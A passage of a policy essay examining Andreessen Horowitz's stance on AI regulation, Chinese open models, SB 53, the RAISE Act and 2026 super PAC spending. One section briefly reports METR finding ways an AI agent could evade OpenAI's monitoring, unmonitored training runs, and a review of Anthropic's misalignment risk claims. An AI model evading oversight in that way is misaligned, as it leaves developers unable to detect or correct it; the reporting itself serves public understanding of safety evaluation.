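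Andreessen Horowitz invested in Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in 2024 and in later rounds. Cursor's head of design was a guest on AI + a16z four days before the Sourcegraph episode. Constantin reported that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, so Andreessen Horowitz had probably given up its direct stake by the time the report came out. It is unclear what the firm received in return. While it held the shares, it stood to gain from a product built on the kind of Chinese model that its podcast had presented as a threat.

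The chairs and the podcast agree that the United States should produce better open models. The chairs propose an American open-weight initiative under "Build the American Alternative," the first heading in the report's recommendations. Congress was already advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to the Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

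They differ on why American companies chose Chinese models. The chairs say companies chose them for their cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and because no American open model can compete on price and quality. The chairs do not blame American AI regulation in any of their five main findings.

They differ on restrictions too. The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists among the proposals an "AI bill of materials", a record of the components in an AI product. These measures are much narrower than a general ban, and a startup without government customers could keep using Qwen. But they go against Liu's advice that government should "take a step back and let the free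 market function".

Ben Horowitz had argued against restrictions on open models that summer. In *Ben Horowitz*, an episode of the main show, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed what would happen if a few frontier labs came to dominate AI. That concern is about competition within the industry, and a Chinese open model can address it as well as an American one. The national-security argument is harder to reconcile with a defense of all open models. The firm had written that the Chinese models behind American AI "should terrify Washington", and lawmakers who agree have a reason to restrict those models as well as encourage American ones.

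## 2026: regulating uses of AI instead of its development

On 20 January 2026, AI + a16z released *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (a16z, 2026), its only episode wholly about regulation. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, questioned Casado and Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer. Chinese open models came up again, but only as one example in a broader argument that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and mostly leave model development alone. Perault had made the same case a year earlier in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025).

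### The argument in the episode

Ramaswamy said President Biden's executive order on AI had shocked the firm because it singled out models by the computing power used to train them and questioned the value of open weights. He argued that American law has typically regulated bad behavior rather than invention. Like Casado in 2024, he took his example from computer security, where writing malware is not in itself a crime but using it to break into other people's computers is. Laws against discrimination and unfair lending likewise apply whether or not a company uses AI.

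That history is oversimplified. Drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it, and federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, even if nobody uses it. Perault brought up cars and airlines, as a lawmaker might, and Casado answered that a computer in an airplane has to meet aviation rules, so regulation already depends on where people put the software. But aviation regulators also approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, which is closer to a rule on development than to a penalty for misuse.

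Casado's main argument was again that lawmakers cannot write a sensible rule without knowing the marginal risk. He said Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, calls marginal risk an open research question. Perault replied that some people think governments tried waiting for research on social media and that waiting failed. Ramaswamy said nobody in 1998 could have foreseen what social media would become. Casado added that social media was a use of the internet, and that hardly anyone wishes the internet had never existed. Neither answer addresses the harm done by waiting, which is what critics of social media policy complain about.

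Casado also said there is "no single definition for AI", so a law that describes the technology will have loopholes. Ramaswamy expected a law written for language models to be irrelevant within about one generation of models. Both therefore prefer laws that do not mention the technology. This works well for fraud, which is illegal however someone commits it, but less well for a danger that comes from the technology itself.

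Ramaswamy then repeated the firm's point that legal work is a bigger burden for a startup than for Google. Casado said "uncertainty really is death" for startups and described an investor who had withdrawn an offer in the previous two weeks because of doubts about regulation. He didn't name either company or the rule that worried the investor. He also thought fear of copyright suits was keeping American companies from releasing open models. Copyright is part of the existing law that the firm wants to rely on, so relying on existing law doesn't remove the uncertainty.

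Rules on use may even be harder on startups than rules on development. In a discussion of legal thresholds, a16z recommended rules on use because they hold all companies accountable "regardless of size". Most startups sell applications, often built on someone else's model. A five-person company that makes an AI hiring tool has to follow a law on such tools, but not a law on training the largest models.

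Casado conceded that if someone showed that developers could build a system they couldn't contain, "then you may have the conversation" about regulating development, but he insisted that nobody had shown this. So he doesn't reject rules on development in principle, and much of his dispute with their supporters is about who has to produce the evidence, and when.

### The federal roadmap and preemption

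The episode notes refer listeners to a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which has nine parts. The firm asks Congress to confirm that existing criminal, civil rights, consumer and antitrust law covers AI, and to give agencies the money and staff to enforce it. The firm also wants parental controls for teenagers and a ban on use by children under 13 without a parent's consent. It calls for worker training, public research, energy and shared computing for small companies, and more use of AI in government.

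Two of the proposals deal with models themselves. A federal office would test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or "the ability to evade human control". The podcast gave loss of control less weight, and Ramaswamy mentioned it mainly as Skynet, the machine villain of the *Terminator* films. Developers of base models would have to publish a short list of "AI model facts", with an exemption for "less powerful" models. To apply that exemption, lawmakers would need to define a model and measure its power, which Casado called a fool's errand.

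On preemption, the firm wants Congress to lead in regulating model development while states police harmful uses within their borders. State courts would still hear lawsuits for damages, so the roadmap is milder than Midha's 2024 call for zero liability. In a later discussion, a16z defended this division on constitutional grounds, arguing that a state that sets rules for building models may in effect set them for the whole country. The worry is reasonable, but Congress could override the states' rules on development and then pass few of its own.

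That prospect helps explain the resistance. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against such efforts, according to The Daily Upside. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House offered a compromise. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. The roadmap contains no such audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

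### What rules on use cannot reach

A rule on use applies once somebody has used a model, but some harm could come earlier, while a developer is still training the model or running it on internal work. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In three weeks, two researchers found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

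The firm could reply that METR found weak safeguards but no injury, and that a developer running its own model is a user like any other. If an agent broke into another company's computers, that company could sue. But it would first have to discover the break-in, and a penalty afterwards would do little if the developer had lost control of the system.

Penalties also deter less as the harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected payment is only $1 million, so it has little financial reason to spend $10 million to prevent the accident. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Andreessen Horowitz could best respond that criminal law also threatens executives and attackers with prison, though prison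 does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

The demand for evidence has the same problem as it did in the debate over SB 1047. Unless developers have to test for danger, proof of danger may come only after an accident. Before release, only the developer can give outside testers access to a model. The federal testing office in the roadmap would partly solve this, but the firm does not propose requiring developers to hand over unreleased models. Its "model facts" include a model's languages and intended uses, but not the results of safety tests.

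METR's other October review gives Casado some support. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because the safeguards were good. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Waiting is therefore more defensible for the models of mid-2026 than for their successors. METR could make this assessment only because Anthropic cooperated.

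Computer attacks are a harder case for the firm. In its roadmap, it acknowledges that AI lets people with "minimal technical skills" attack critical infrastructure, but concludes that "AI does not create net-new incremental risk" because defenders gain as well. That is true only where defenders can repair their systems as fast as attackers find the holes, and hospitals and water utilities often can't. The Trump administration favors light regulation, but it acted before any attack. On 12 June 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI, it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. The decision doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, but it suggests that without a law on development, the government may improvise restrictions overnight, which startups would find harder to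 plan for than a published rule.

### The laws that passed: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed rules on AI development. California passed SB 53 first. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The table compares the two laws' main duties with the disclosures in the firm's roadmap.

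| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | a16z's roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers above similar limits | Developers of base models, except less powerful ones |
| Must publish | A safety plan, and a report on each new model | A safety plan | Basic facts, such as release date and intended uses |
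| Must report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None given |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | A proposal only |

SB 53 also covers some of what a rule on use would miss, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Neither law requires developers to get a license before releasing a model.

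The firm's general position implies opposition to both laws, since a16z wants the federal government to govern the "design, construction, and performance" of models. It also dislikes thresholds based on computing power. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the firm, called a law with such a threshold "a time bomb", and Perault proposed thresholds based on a company's market presence instead. The revenue limit in both laws is roughly what Perault proposed, and it exempts nearly every startup from the main duties.

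There is little evidence yet of harm to startups. SB 53 had been in force for less than three weeks when the January episode came out, and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 2027. Casado's story of the withdrawn offer is about uncertainty over many proposals, so it can't show what either law has done. If anything, it is a reason to settle on one clear rule, which could regulate development as easily as use.

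### How the feed treats advanced AI

The case for waiting is stronger if AI is unlikely to become dangerous soon. In the January episode, Ramaswamy said there was an "emerging consensus" among engineers that current methods will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most mental work. He cited Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field. There was no such consensus, since two equally prominent pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned of catastrophic risk.

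Several guests on AI + a16z lean toward Ramaswamy's view. Pedro Domingos, whom Casado interviewed in November 2024, wrote in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* that the real trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and already run the world. This is a serious concern about bad automated decisions, but it offers little guidance on more intelligent systems.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made a more technical case on 17 March 2026. According to the notes on Play Podcasts, his experiments showed that transformers, the type of network behind language models, update their predictions in a mathematically predictable way as they take in new information. He argued that this doesn't make them conscious, and that AGI would require models to keep learning after training and to move from matching patterns to understanding cause and effect.

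That autumn's AI results in mathematics show how much a model can do without meeting Misra's conditions. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer-checkable version of the proof followed within a day. The models could not have copied the proof, because nobody had found one. Misra could fairly answer that mathematics needs no knowledge of physical causes, and that a proof checker gives a model clearer feedback than the world does. His conditions may still describe AGI correctly, but they are a poor guide to danger, because a model could find flaws in software, much as it finds proofs, without meeting them.

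In an interview on 10 March, Amjad Masad made the optimistic case, contrasting empowerment with existential risk. His company, Replit, which a16z has backed, offers good evidence of empowerment, since people with no technical background use its product to build software. But a tool that lets an amateur write a useful program can also help an amateur write a harmful one, as a16z acknowledges in its own roadmap.

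### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

While the partners argued on podcasts, the firm's founders were funding an election campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC the firm helped launch in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national standard. News reports often describe its money as coming from the firm. Fortune (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz itself as a backer, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) attributed one $25 million sum to the firm and its founders together.

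Federal filings show that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* classes these as individual donations, "not from the company itself". Their $50 million was about two-thirds of the $75.5 million that the main committee had raised by the end of March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave nearly all the rest. Casado and the other partners did not make these gifts, but the group's aims are close to those of the firm's roadmap. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that Andreessen also backs a group that does not disclose its donors and says it has $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers.

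The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

The networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but this was a limited victory for Leading the Future because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to *Leading the Future AI Super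 PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

After that, Leading the Future became more cautious. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In South Carolina's Senate race, American Mission (the network's Republican arm) and a super PAC that supports data centers spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. American Mission's candidate in a close Montana race also lost.

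Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. In Florida, its Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported with $259,574. Leading the Future's spokesman told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), and by that standard friendly winners in safe seats count as successes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) discounts such wins because those candidates were always going to win, and finds that in competitive races most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money had gone to backing losing candidates.

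The results are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI law than either network might like. Democrats won large majorities in both houses, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But someone who objects to a data center's noise or electricity use may have no opinion on safety tests for models.

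The new Congress may not pass the strict rules the firm fears. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation, and neither Democratic majority is near the two-thirds needed to override him. The states are a more immediate problem for the firm. Democrats gained full control of six more states and now hold 30 governorships, so further state laws on AI development could well pass before Congress agrees whether to preempt them.
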